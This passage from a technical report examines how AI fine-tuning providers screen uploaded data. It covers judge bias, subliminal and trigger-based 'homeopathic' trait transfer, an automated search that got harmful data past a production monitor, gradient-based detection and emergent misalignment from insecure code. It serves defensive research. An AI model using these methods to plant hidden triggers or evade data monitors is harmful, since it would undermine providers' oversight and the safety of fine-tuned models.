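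There is good evidence that models favor answers from their own family when they compare quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from models in four open families, each choosing the better of two answers. A family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other three. Better answers alone can't explain this gap, because the comparison held the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Predictability seems to explain much of it. The judges' average token probabilities correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from their own family and 4 for the rest, and accounting for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%. Low perplexity may therefore help own-style data both to pass filters for unusual text and to be judged more favorably. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found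 that Claude and GPT judges tend to give higher scores to their own families, though Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues come closest to measuring whether judges excuse harmful replies from their own model family, which is different from preferring those replies. They analysed 7,489 verdicts from the three *CAREBench* judges. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model's replies failed, they found that the odds of a judge calling a reply unacceptable were about 30% lower when the reply came from the judge's own family. The effect is modest, since the raw failure rates showed no strong pattern of this kind.

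If this effect carried over to uploads, it would lower a detection rate of 80% to about 74%. The 5,000-row file with ten harmful rows would then have a 62% chance of rejection instead of 71%. The effect is worth correcting, but the threshold and the limit on flags matter more.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) found no sign of family bias when GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled harm in simulated counselling. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of replies from Gemini 2.5. This is weak evidence against family bias, because agreement was low everywhere and an agreement rate doesn't show which judge was more lenient. None of these studies screened fine-tuning files, and no published study seems to have measured how leniently a provider's judge treats uploads that its own model wrote.

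How the provider presents a row to the judge could also matter. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same action either as their own earlier turn in the conversation or as a quotation in a user's message in a new conversation. Models often rated the action as less risky when it appeared as their own turn. In one test, they were five times more likely in that format to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions planted in the project's files. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just produced itself, and telling a model that it was the author did not by itself cause the bias.

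A training row is already formatted as a conversation, with the uploaded answer in the model's turn, so adding a question about safety at the end would recreate the format that produced the bias. A provider can avoid this with no extra work by quoting the whole row in a fresh conversation.

A judge from another model family is a further safeguard. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used one judge from the Llama family and one from Qwen to reduce any bias from a shared origin. A provider that doesn't want to send customers' data to a competitor can run an open model on its own servers.

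### When no single row is harmful

A content classifier is correct to pass every row of a file like Alpaca or Dolly. Lowering the threshold would flag the rows closest to a prohibited category, but there is no particular reason to think those rows cause the damage.

*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) concludes that checks on single examples are limited in principle and calls for checks across many examples. The bound on detection from single examples also supports this conclusion.

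A provider can still learn more from a row-level classifier by keeping the scores instead of only the flags. Suppose harmless files from insurance companies average 1.1 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between rows. A file of 1,000 rows that averages 1.2 is about 16 standard errors higher, even though hardly any of its rows reach a threshold of 1.7. Averaging the scores turns the row-level check into a dataset-level one, with the usual difficulty that harmless files also differ from each other. Averaging also helps only if the harm in the file is related to the categories the classifier scores.

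A judge could instead read a large sample of the file and predict what training on it would do. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) benchmarks such predictions on 32 datasets. Ten target a particular failure, six are harmless, and 16 are real training collections with a known proportion of bad examples mixed in. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built has more evidence because it can question the fine-tuned model as well as read the data.

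A content classifier has the least to detect when the uploaded examples are answers from an altered copy of the original model. For example, lists of numbers that pass on a liking for owls to a model trained on them don't fall into any prohibited category. A more capable judge with a longer policy would have the same problem, because it would still evaluate what the examples mean.

Determined attackers can also adapt to a check. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, gave an automated search access to a monitor similar to Anthropic's production monitor. With enough attempts, the search could produce harmful training data that passed the monitor. The test was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is one of several defences Anthropic uses, so the result doesn't measure what share of real uploads would get through.

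### What wrong rejections cost customers

No provider publishes how often it rejects harmless files. The only evidence is complaints, mostly on OpenAI's developer forum, from people who could not get a file accepted. These describe what a rejection is like, but they can't be used to estimate a false positive rate, because nobody else has seen the files, some of the rejections may have been right, and customers whose jobs ran smoothly had no reason to post.

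In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who was training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse reported that OpenAI had blocked the file. The data included some crude language, and the same task had run on GPT-3.5. The notice did not identify the offending rows. OpenAI's support staff suggested removing problematic content and checking the data with the public moderation tool. The researcher replied that dropping rows would make the new model impossible to compare with earlier ones. The researcher then tried a public benchmark dataset of tweets, which OpenAI also blocked.

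Other customers followed the advice about the moderation tool without success. One in the same discussion removed the 17 of 900 examples that the tool flagged and received the same rejection. *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* and *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* contain similar accounts, and a customer in the second asked whether OpenAI applies a hidden limit to the combined risk of all rows. Such a limit would be consistent with reports that small subsets of a blocked file sometimes passed, but so would several other explanations. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, described a file that failed for violence on Microsoft's service although OpenAI's tool had not flagged it.

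Some of the reported decisions look arbitrary. A customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* started two jobs at once with data that differed only in whether the standing instructions were labeled "system" or "developer". One job finished, and OpenAI blocked the other. Another customer, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before it passed.

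Two people in the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* said ChatGPT had written all or most of their training data. One described the content as innocuous. The other wondered whether OpenAI was trying to block model-written data, though nothing in the thread supports that suspicion. Their reports suggest that harmless data written in the model's own style can fail a content check even when it looks normal.

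Customers who want to make a model safer may also have their files rejected. A file that teaches a model to refuse has to include requests the model should refuse, and according to a reply in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, the initial scan can reject a file for containing them. A classifier that scores only the request would probably make this mistake, but a judge that reads the request and the answer together could avoid it.

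OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* acknowledges that a cautious filter sometimes flags safe text in the Playground, the company's page for trying out models. It points users to a button for reporting errors. The customers with blocked training files describe emailing support and waiting, in one case for almost three weeks without a reply.

Telling customers which rows were flagged, as Microsoft's service is designed to do, would let an honest customer fix a file or contest the decision, but it would also show an attacker which rows to change. Withholding this information only slows attackers down, since several customers worked out by trial and error what would pass. A provider could offer human review to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and tell everyone else only which category was flagged. Reviewers would then spend their time on the hate-speech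 researchers and forum moderators whom an automatic limit repeatedly rejects.

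## How can data with nothing harmful in it change a model?

Harmless text can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects because the same weights produce everything the model writes. Training that makes certain lists of numbers more likely also slightly shifts the probabilities of animal names, languages and opinions. These shifts usually produce no consistent change, but they can add up to a trait if a version of the model with that trait wrote the lists.

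When a teacher model with a trait writes answers about something unrelated, a student model trained on those answers picks up the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version of their paper in April 2026. The effect normally occurs only if the teacher and student started from the same model. A fine-tuning service meets that condition when it receives data written in its model's own style.

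### Owls and number lists

In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They filtered out any reference to owls, then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the remaining data. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students trained on a neutral model's numbers. These figures come from the Live Science article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

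In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), student models picked up traits from lists of numbers that had passed a stricter version of the original filter. This version kept only lists of five to ten whole numbers between 1 and 999, and discarded any list containing one of 13 culturally loaded numbers, such as 13, 666 and 911.

Two controls suggest that the numbers don't contain a code for owls that any model could learn. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Shuffling the numbers across all the answers sharply reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model. The signal in that model must lie mostly in the order of the numbers or their fit with the prompt, so a check that counted how often each number appears would miss most of it.

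Counting how often each number appears might work for other models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in four OLMo models.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

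### Why the shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a single small training step, which Zhang and Chen (2026) restate in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$. The teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta_T$, which lowers a loss $L_T$ that measures how far a model is from having the trait. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the model's outputs on input $x$, and $J_x$ for the table of derivatives that describes how those outputs respond to each weight at $\theta_0$. To first order, meaning that terms with the square of the change are small enough to ignore, the teacher's outputs move by

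$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta_T)-f(x;\theta_0)\approx J_x\Delta_T$$

The student now takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size $\alpha$, its weights change by

$$\Delta_S=\alpha\sum_x J_x^{\top}J_x\,\Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two changes, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, is a sum of squares:

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\alpha\sum_x\lVert J_x\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

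If the teacher also took one plain gradient step, $\Delta_T=-\varepsilon\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$, then the student's step changes the teacher's loss by

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S=-\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\sum_x\lVert J_x\Delta_T\rVert^2\le 0$$

To first order, then, imitating the teacher cannot move the student away from the teacher's goal, whatever the inputs are. It may not move the student towards that goal either, because the sum is zero if the teacher's change does not affect its outputs for those inputs.

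A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose the teacher's weights changed by 0.1 and 0.2 when it acquired a liking for owls. Its output on a number prompt rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and 1 per unit of the second, so the output rose by 0.5. Training the student to match this output changes its weights in proportion to 1.5 and 0.5. The inner product with the teacher's change is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 0.5 squared. Because this is positive, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, even though the student's first weight changes more and the teacher's second weight did.

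A student from a different model might have an output that falls by 3 per unit of the first weight. Closing the same gap then changes its weights in proportion to −1.5 and 0.5, and the inner product is −0.05. The inner product is therefore not guaranteed to be positive when the starting weights differ.

A customer's file contains sampled answers rather than the teacher's raw outputs, but on average the argument still holds. The pushes on the weights, which cancel in a plain sample of the model's own answers, no longer do so when a slightly altered teacher gives answer $a$ a probability $p_T$ instead of the original $p_0$. The inner product of what remains with the teacher's change is again made of squares:

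$$\sum_a\left(p_T(a)-p_0(a)\right)\nabla\log p_0(a)\cdot\Delta_T\approx\sum_a p_0(a)\left(\nabla\log p_0(a)\cdot\Delta_T\right)^2\ge 0$$

For small changes, the right-hand side is about twice the KL divergence between the teacher's answers and the original model's. Data that change the student in this way therefore differ statistically from the original model's answers, though a provider still has to know which difference to look for.

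### From one step to real training

Real training takes thousands of steps, and the theorem covers only the first. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, show why its proof does not extend to later steps. With one step from a shared start, the student's update involves a matrix multiplied by its own transpose, which can never reverse a direction. After many steps, the weights of both models have moved and other examples have contributed to the teacher's change, so the two factors no longer match. Part of the update keeps the favourable form, but it has to outweigh the rest to prevent a reversal.

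*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) states that the trait grows if the accumulated signal along its direction exceeds the accumulated noise. This condition is nearly true by definition. Researchers can use it to decide what to measure, but not to predict when transfer will happen.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) measures this effect in a small image classifier. A teacher model learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student model saw only random noise and learned to copy three extra outputs of the teacher that have nothing to do with digits. It still reached 55.3% accuracy on real digits, where guessing gives about 10%. Across 100 runs, 78% of the copying steps also helped with digit recognition, though the gradients for the two tasks were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075.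 When the researchers removed the helpful part from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. Very weak alignment can therefore add up to a large change over many steps.

Changing the teacher more can increase transfer only up to a point. Zhang and Chen found that students of small networks first improved as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, then got worse because the first-order approximation stopped holding. In another test, they trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals and had students copy only its outputs on handwritten digits. A narrow network picked up about 41% of the confusion. Two convolutional networks (the standard design for images) picked up almost none, evidently because the digit outputs in those two cases contained too little information about the teacher's change.

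Most language-model experiments depart from the theorem more fundamentally, because the teacher is the original model with an added instruction and unchanged weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction, much as adding a fixed vector would. Training a student on the numbers the teacher then generates produces a similar shift in it.

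Blank and colleagues tested this with two interventions. When they removed the vector while the teacher was writing, students picked up almost none of the trait. When they reset the trained student's activity along its own learned direction to the original level, more than half of the trait disappeared. The vector affects animal names in a way people can interpret, but its effect on numbers depends on accidental connections inside one model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this account with the finding that adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights made the transfer stronger.

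### When the transfer fails

Subliminal learning fails easily, and whether it works depends partly on the trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, Blank and colleagues could not produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs by adding the corresponding vector directly, and students trained on numbers did not pick up those preferences either. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructed teachers passed on a simple preference in only one of four models tested, and that transfer failed for phrases relating several ideas.

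Transfer also depends on the training method. Providers and researchers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The size of that set depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak when the rank was too low or too high, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64. But Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so doing this is not a dependable safeguard. The effect of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is also disputed. Plain gradient descent failed to produce transfer for Blank and colleagues, but produced it for Tang and colleagues at a much higher learning rate.

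The trait can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, using its default system prompt, on numbers written by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without any system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Anyone who tests such a student without the customer's system prompt could easily conclude that the training had no effect.

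A student is much more likely to pick up its teacher's preference when both start from the same model, but transfer can also happen without a shared start. Tang and colleagues counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every comparable control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs passed this test, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. When they had different initial weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% passed, which is still far above chance. The median rise in those runs was only 0.8 points, although one reached 61.1. The models had 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfers between different models often came after training so long that it damaged their general language ability. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences crossed model families through filtered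 prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

More complex traits can transfer as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. The copy then answered 11,000 everyday instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, and a variant of the method raised it to 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. Counting letters is a useful skill, and nothing in the file would justify rejecting it at upload.

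The signal can be present even when transfer fails. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) looked for the system prompt that made a set of number lists most predictable to the original model. Their method identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It sometimes succeeded even when the student had learned nothing from the data.

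A provider has the weights required for this search. The best statistical test also requires probabilities from the altered copy, which a provider otherwise lacks, but the recovered prompt can be used in place of that copy. On cat, dog, eagle and owl data, the average loss was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the true ones.

The method describes the data, but somebody still has to decide whether what it describes is a problem. For example, a fish restaurant's reviews would presumably yield a prompt about loving fish. The method was also less reliable when the researchers altered the teacher's internal activity directly instead of giving the teacher an instruction. It still looks more promising than reading the lists, and the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built had a low detection rate on subliminal learning.

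### Ordinary data that strengthen the effect

Harmless examples sometimes dilute a trait, as one would expect. In an earlier study that Clarke and colleagues cite, subliminal transfer almost vanished when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported the opposite result and named it homeopathic learning, after the discredited belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

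Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German, whether or not a prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the original model had written for prompts with other names or no name. A new student trained on the combined data answered in German to 72.0% of prompts containing Michael and to none of the control prompts.

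Longer training doesn't explain this. A student trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture gave no German answers, and training on 100,000 lists from the German teacher, with no ordinary lists, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. Gemma-3-4b-it, an open Google model, went from 0% to 98.7% German answers when the researchers added ordinary lists. The owl preference followed the same pattern. Training on 10,000 lists from a teacher with that preference raised the student's preference by 0.4 percentage points on prompts with the trigger, relative to prompts with other names. With 100,000 ordinary lists added, the increase was 49.8 points.

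Homeopathic learning can happen without a teacher model. Clarke and colleagues took obsolete bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) and used them as answers to requests from a user named Michael. After fine-tuning on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other people, answered with bird names from the same book that are still in use, the rate rose to 71.9%. The researchers found that the AI judge scoring these answers was lenient, but under the same judge the rate stayed low for users with other names.

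### Telling the task from the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the German teacher's lists, two features always occur together: the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael). The data cannot show which of them goes with German. Let $t$ be the part of the trait that the fitted model attributes to the task, and $g$ the part it attributes to the trigger. With $n_p$ lists from the German teacher and $n_c$ ordinary lists, the fit minimises

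$$n_p(1-t-g)^2+(a+n_c)\,t^2+c\,g^2$$

The first term is smallest when the two parts add up to the full trait with both features present. The second is smallest when the task alone produces no trait. The constants $a$ and $c$ come from a penalty that keeps the student close to the original model. The penalty works like $a$ extra examples of the task without the trait and $c$ extra examples of the trigger without it. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is present throughout the example while the trigger is a single name. Attributing the trait to the task therefore adds a smaller penalty than attributing it to the trigger.

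Setting the derivatives to zero gives $n_p(1-t-g)=(a+n_c)t=cg$. Solving for $g$ and multiplying $n_c$ by a similarity factor $q$ yields their formula:

$$g=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

The factor $q$ is 1 when the ordinary examples involve the same task and 0 when they are unrelated. A chat prompt that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so $g$ is the share of the trait that appears there. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the formula can be compared with the experiments on Qwen3-8B:

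| Training file | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger | Measured German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 German-teacher lists | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 30,000 German-teacher lists | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 5,000 German-teacher and 100,000 ordinary lists | 0.01 | 0.76 | 72.0% |
| 10,000 German-teacher and 40,000 ordinary lists | 0.03 | 0.84 | 46.4% |
| 10,000 German-teacher lists and 40,000 everyday instructions | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0% |

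If the training data has no ordinary number lists, fine-tuning links German to writing numbers, where it has no visible effect. Adding ordinary lists rules out that link, so German can be linked only to the name. Everyday instructions don't help because they provide no evidence about number lists.

The model gets the pattern right but not the details. It overestimates the fourth row, where training ran for only half as many passes. For a file of fixed size with $q=1$, it predicts the strongest effect when about half the lists come from the German teacher, but the measured peaks were at 30% and 35%. It also can't explain why Gemma learned the trait from 50,000 or more of the German teacher's lists without any ordinary ones. Clarke and colleagues present it as a simplified hypothesis, and that description seems right.

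### Checking a file in parts

A provider that split such a file and trained a trial model on each part would find nothing wrong with either. Neither the German teacher's lists nor the ordinary lists produce German on their own. The effect of the ordinary lists depends on what else is in the file, so adding up the two results would not help, and finding one part harmless doesn't show that the whole file is harmless.

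A trial run on a random sample could also understate the effect of full training, even if the sample preserves the proportions. A tenth of the 105,000 lists would contain about 500 from the German teacher and 10,000 ordinary ones, for which the formula gives 0.24, compared with 0.76 for the full set. Clarke and colleagues found that the same proportion could produce a high rate in a large training set and 0% in a small one.

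When the researchers removed the trigger by deleting the names from every example, the rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried. They also suggest removing or standardising templates and tags that identify where examples came from, but haven't tested this. A provider wouldn't know in advance that a name was the feature to remove, and many customers need names in their data.

A dataset-level check can compare the lists written for Michael with those written for other people in the same file, so the provider doesn't need to know what is normal for this customer. But the provider would have to repeat the comparison for every plausible trigger, using a measure that can detect the difference. Comparing gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights, might reveal a difference that no reader could see.

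### Does a customer need an altered copy?

Providers of closed models don't release the weights, so few customers have an altered copy of the model to generate their fine-tuning data. How much this limits subliminal learning depends on what kind of model can act as the teacher that generates the data.

| Result | Source of the answers | What a customer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Owl preference in GPT-4.1 | Original model with an instruction | Ordinary access to the model |
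| German answers to Michael | Original model with an instruction | Ordinary access to the model |
| Better letter counting | Fine-tuned copy | A fine-tuned copy that can write answers |
| French answers after a female name | Fine-tuned copy, with its token probabilities | More than a file of text can hold |
| 19th-century persona | A book from 1838 | No model |

An instruction can be enough to make a model produce such data, and anyone who can use the original model can give it one. Honest customers do this routinely. For example, a shop might tell a model to write cheerful replies, then fine-tune the model on those replies without the instruction so that it is cheerful by default. The owl experiment used the same method, so a provider could hardly ban it without also blocking these customers. If the provider still has records of the requests, it could look up which instruction produced the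 answers.

The objection is stronger for elaborate traits. In *Beyond Owls*, the French trait appeared on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. But the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible tokens at each position, whereas an upload file holds only the tokens the teacher chose. In the same paper, a student learned to imitate a small random neural network from such probabilities, but learned none of the network's numerical pattern from sampled text alone. Letter counting did transfer through sampled text, but the teacher was a fine-tuned copy. A customer could get such a copy from the service itself, but only through an earlier job that passed the provider's checks.

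Harmful traits are probably harder to obtain with an instruction alone, since the original model may refuse to adopt them. The publisher's summary on Nature Asia lists the original study's use of simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, as a limitation. Clarke and colleagues tested only small open models, apart from an image classifier, so nobody yet knows how strong homeopathic learning is in the large models that providers host.

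Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the non-profit FAR.AI who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that accidents at the largest AI companies are more likely than deliberate misuse. These companies often train new models on the output of older ones. According to Clarke and colleagues, this could go wrong if a company combines answers from several specialised models and one of them has an unnoticed trait. The other models would supply the ordinary data, and the subject of the model with the trait would become the trigger for it.

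## Can data be judged by their effect on the model?

A provider can score a training example by how it would change the model instead of by its content. The provider calculates the change that training on the example would cause, then compares it with the change from known harmful examples. If the two are similar, the example is suspect, even if it contains only a recipe or a list of numbers. This method requires access to the model's weights.

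### Comparing gradients

The gradient of an example records, for every weight in the model, how much the loss on that example would rise if the weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight the opposite way. Write $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ and $g(z)=\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)$ for its gradient. One training step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,g(z)$. To first order, the loss on another example $z'$ then falls by

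$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta-\eta\,g(z))\approx\eta\;g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

If the loss gradients of an uploaded row and a harmful answer have a positive dot product, training on the row makes the harmful answer more likely.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two gradients by the product of their lengths, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Suppose a model has only two weights, a harmful answer has the gradient (3, 4), and a cake recipe has the gradient (4, 3). The dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Training on this recipe would make the harmful answer more likely almost as efficiently as training on the harmful answer itself. A recipe with the gradient (4, −3) has a similarity of 0, so training on it would have no first-order effect on the likelihood of the harmful answer.

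He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this idea to look for the rows of Alpaca and Dolly that weaken a model's refusals. Their reference set was tiny: ten harmful answers to requests about illegal activities, and ten safe answers to the same requests. They averaged the gradients of each group and scored every row by

$$\text{score}(z)=g(z)\cdot\bar g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot\bar g_{\text{safe}}$$

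The researchers scaled all gradients to the same length because short answers otherwise ranked highest. They also used only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually starts either to refuse or to help.

To test the ranking, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 rows at a time and measured its harmful-response rate. The 100 highest-scoring Alpaca rows raised the rate from 0% to 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for random rows and 3.8% for the lowest-scoring ones. For Dolly, the figures were 53.3%, 8.2% and 17.5%, so even the lowest-scoring rows did more damage than random ones.

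The safe answers in the reference set were essential. When He and colleagues scored Dolly only by similarity to harmful answers, the ranking was reversed, with the highest-scoring rows giving a rate of 4.9% and the lowest-scoring rows 47.9%. The gradients of a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request probably have much in common, such as the topic, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

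High-scoring rows were often lists, bullet points or mathematics, so a filter like this would remove more of a maths-tutoring company's data than most customers' data. The method scores each row separately, and the 2024 experiments didn't include data written in the model's own style.

### SimpleLoRIF

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so storing one for every row of a large dataset is impractical. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a less resource-intensive method called SimpleLoRIF, a simplified version of an earlier technique, LoRIF.

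It starts by shrinking the gradient of each layer. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights. For one training example, the gradient of that table combines two things: the layer's input at each token, $X$, and the error signal that comes back to the layer's output at each token, $\delta Y$. SimpleLoRIF multiplies both by fixed random matrices that cut them down to 32 numbers per token, and only then combines them:

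$$M=(\delta Y\,P_{\text{out}})^{\top}(X\,P_{\text{in}})$$

The result is a 32-by-32 table of 1,024 numbers, regardless of the layer's size. Without projection, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need a million. Random projection preserves dot products on average, so similar gradients usually remain similar.

The next step makes a rank-one approximation of the table $M$, a single column of numbers times a single row, $M\approx uv^{\top}$. This takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. It works well to the extent that one pattern dominates the gradient.

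The score of an uploaded row $z$ against a harmful example $z'$ is the dot product of their compressed gradients, added up over the layers:

$$s(z,z')=\sum_{\text{layers}}(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')$$

For a layer with $u=(1,2)$, $v=(3,1)$, $u'=(2,1)$ and $v'=(1,1)$, the dot products $u\cdot u'$ and $v\cdot v'$ are both 4, so the layer contributes $4\times 4=16$. Rebuilding the tables $uv^\top$ and $u'v'^\top$ and multiplying them entry by entry gives the same total, $6+2+6+2=16$, but takes far more work when the tables are large.

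The biggest saving comes from using only part of the network. A language model is a stack of blocks, and gradients are calculated backwards from the output. SimpleLoRIF calculates them only for the last four blocks. In trials on mathematics problems, two blocks gave noticeably worse results than four, while six or eight were hardly better. SimpleLoRIF also drops LoRIF's curvature correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes as the weights move. Reddy and colleagues argue that a provider who only wants to rank rows doesn't need it.

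With these savings, they processed 939,343 examples in 61 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, one chip would process a 5,000-row file in under three minutes. However, the gradients came from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Computing them with a provider's own, much larger model would take longer, roughly in proportion to the model's size.

### The insecure-code test

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe this effect, called emergent misalignment, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests, each containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions, asserting for example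 that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

Similar training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content. A code scanner could find the security flaws, but it would find the same flaws in the harmless teaching version.

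Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients reveal the connection between insecure code and misaligned answers. They collected misaligned answers, none about programming, from two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the insecure code. They then scored each of the 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by its average gradient similarity to those answers.

The AUC for separating insecure examples from secure ones was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

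Those figures overstate how useful the method is for screening, because the gradients came from models that were already misaligned. With the original models, which are all a provider has before training, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. A value below 0.5 means the secure code tended to look more suspicious than the insecure code. The misaligned models had also trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, which might account for some of the difference.

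Even an AUC of 0.865 is modest for checking individual rows. If the scores of secure and insecure examples followed bell curves of equal width, a provider that accepted a 1% false positive rate would detect about 22% of the insecure examples at that AUC, and about 2.5% at an AUC of 0.604. Averaging scores over the whole file would help, but only if the provider had matched secure code from a similar customer for comparison.

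The method looks better suited to finding the cause of a failed safety test than to preventing the failure. After the test, the provider has a misaligned model and its bad answers, and can trace those answers back to the file. The answers should come from the same model that processes them, though. When the misaligned Qwen model processed the Mistral model's answers, the AUC fell to 0.247.

### SafeTulu

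Gradients from an original model did better at a less specific task, finding ordinary rows that weaken safety in general. Reddy and colleagues scored every row of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset. They clustered the unsafe answers and compared each row with the nearest cluster. Then they removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3 and named the remainder SafeTulu.

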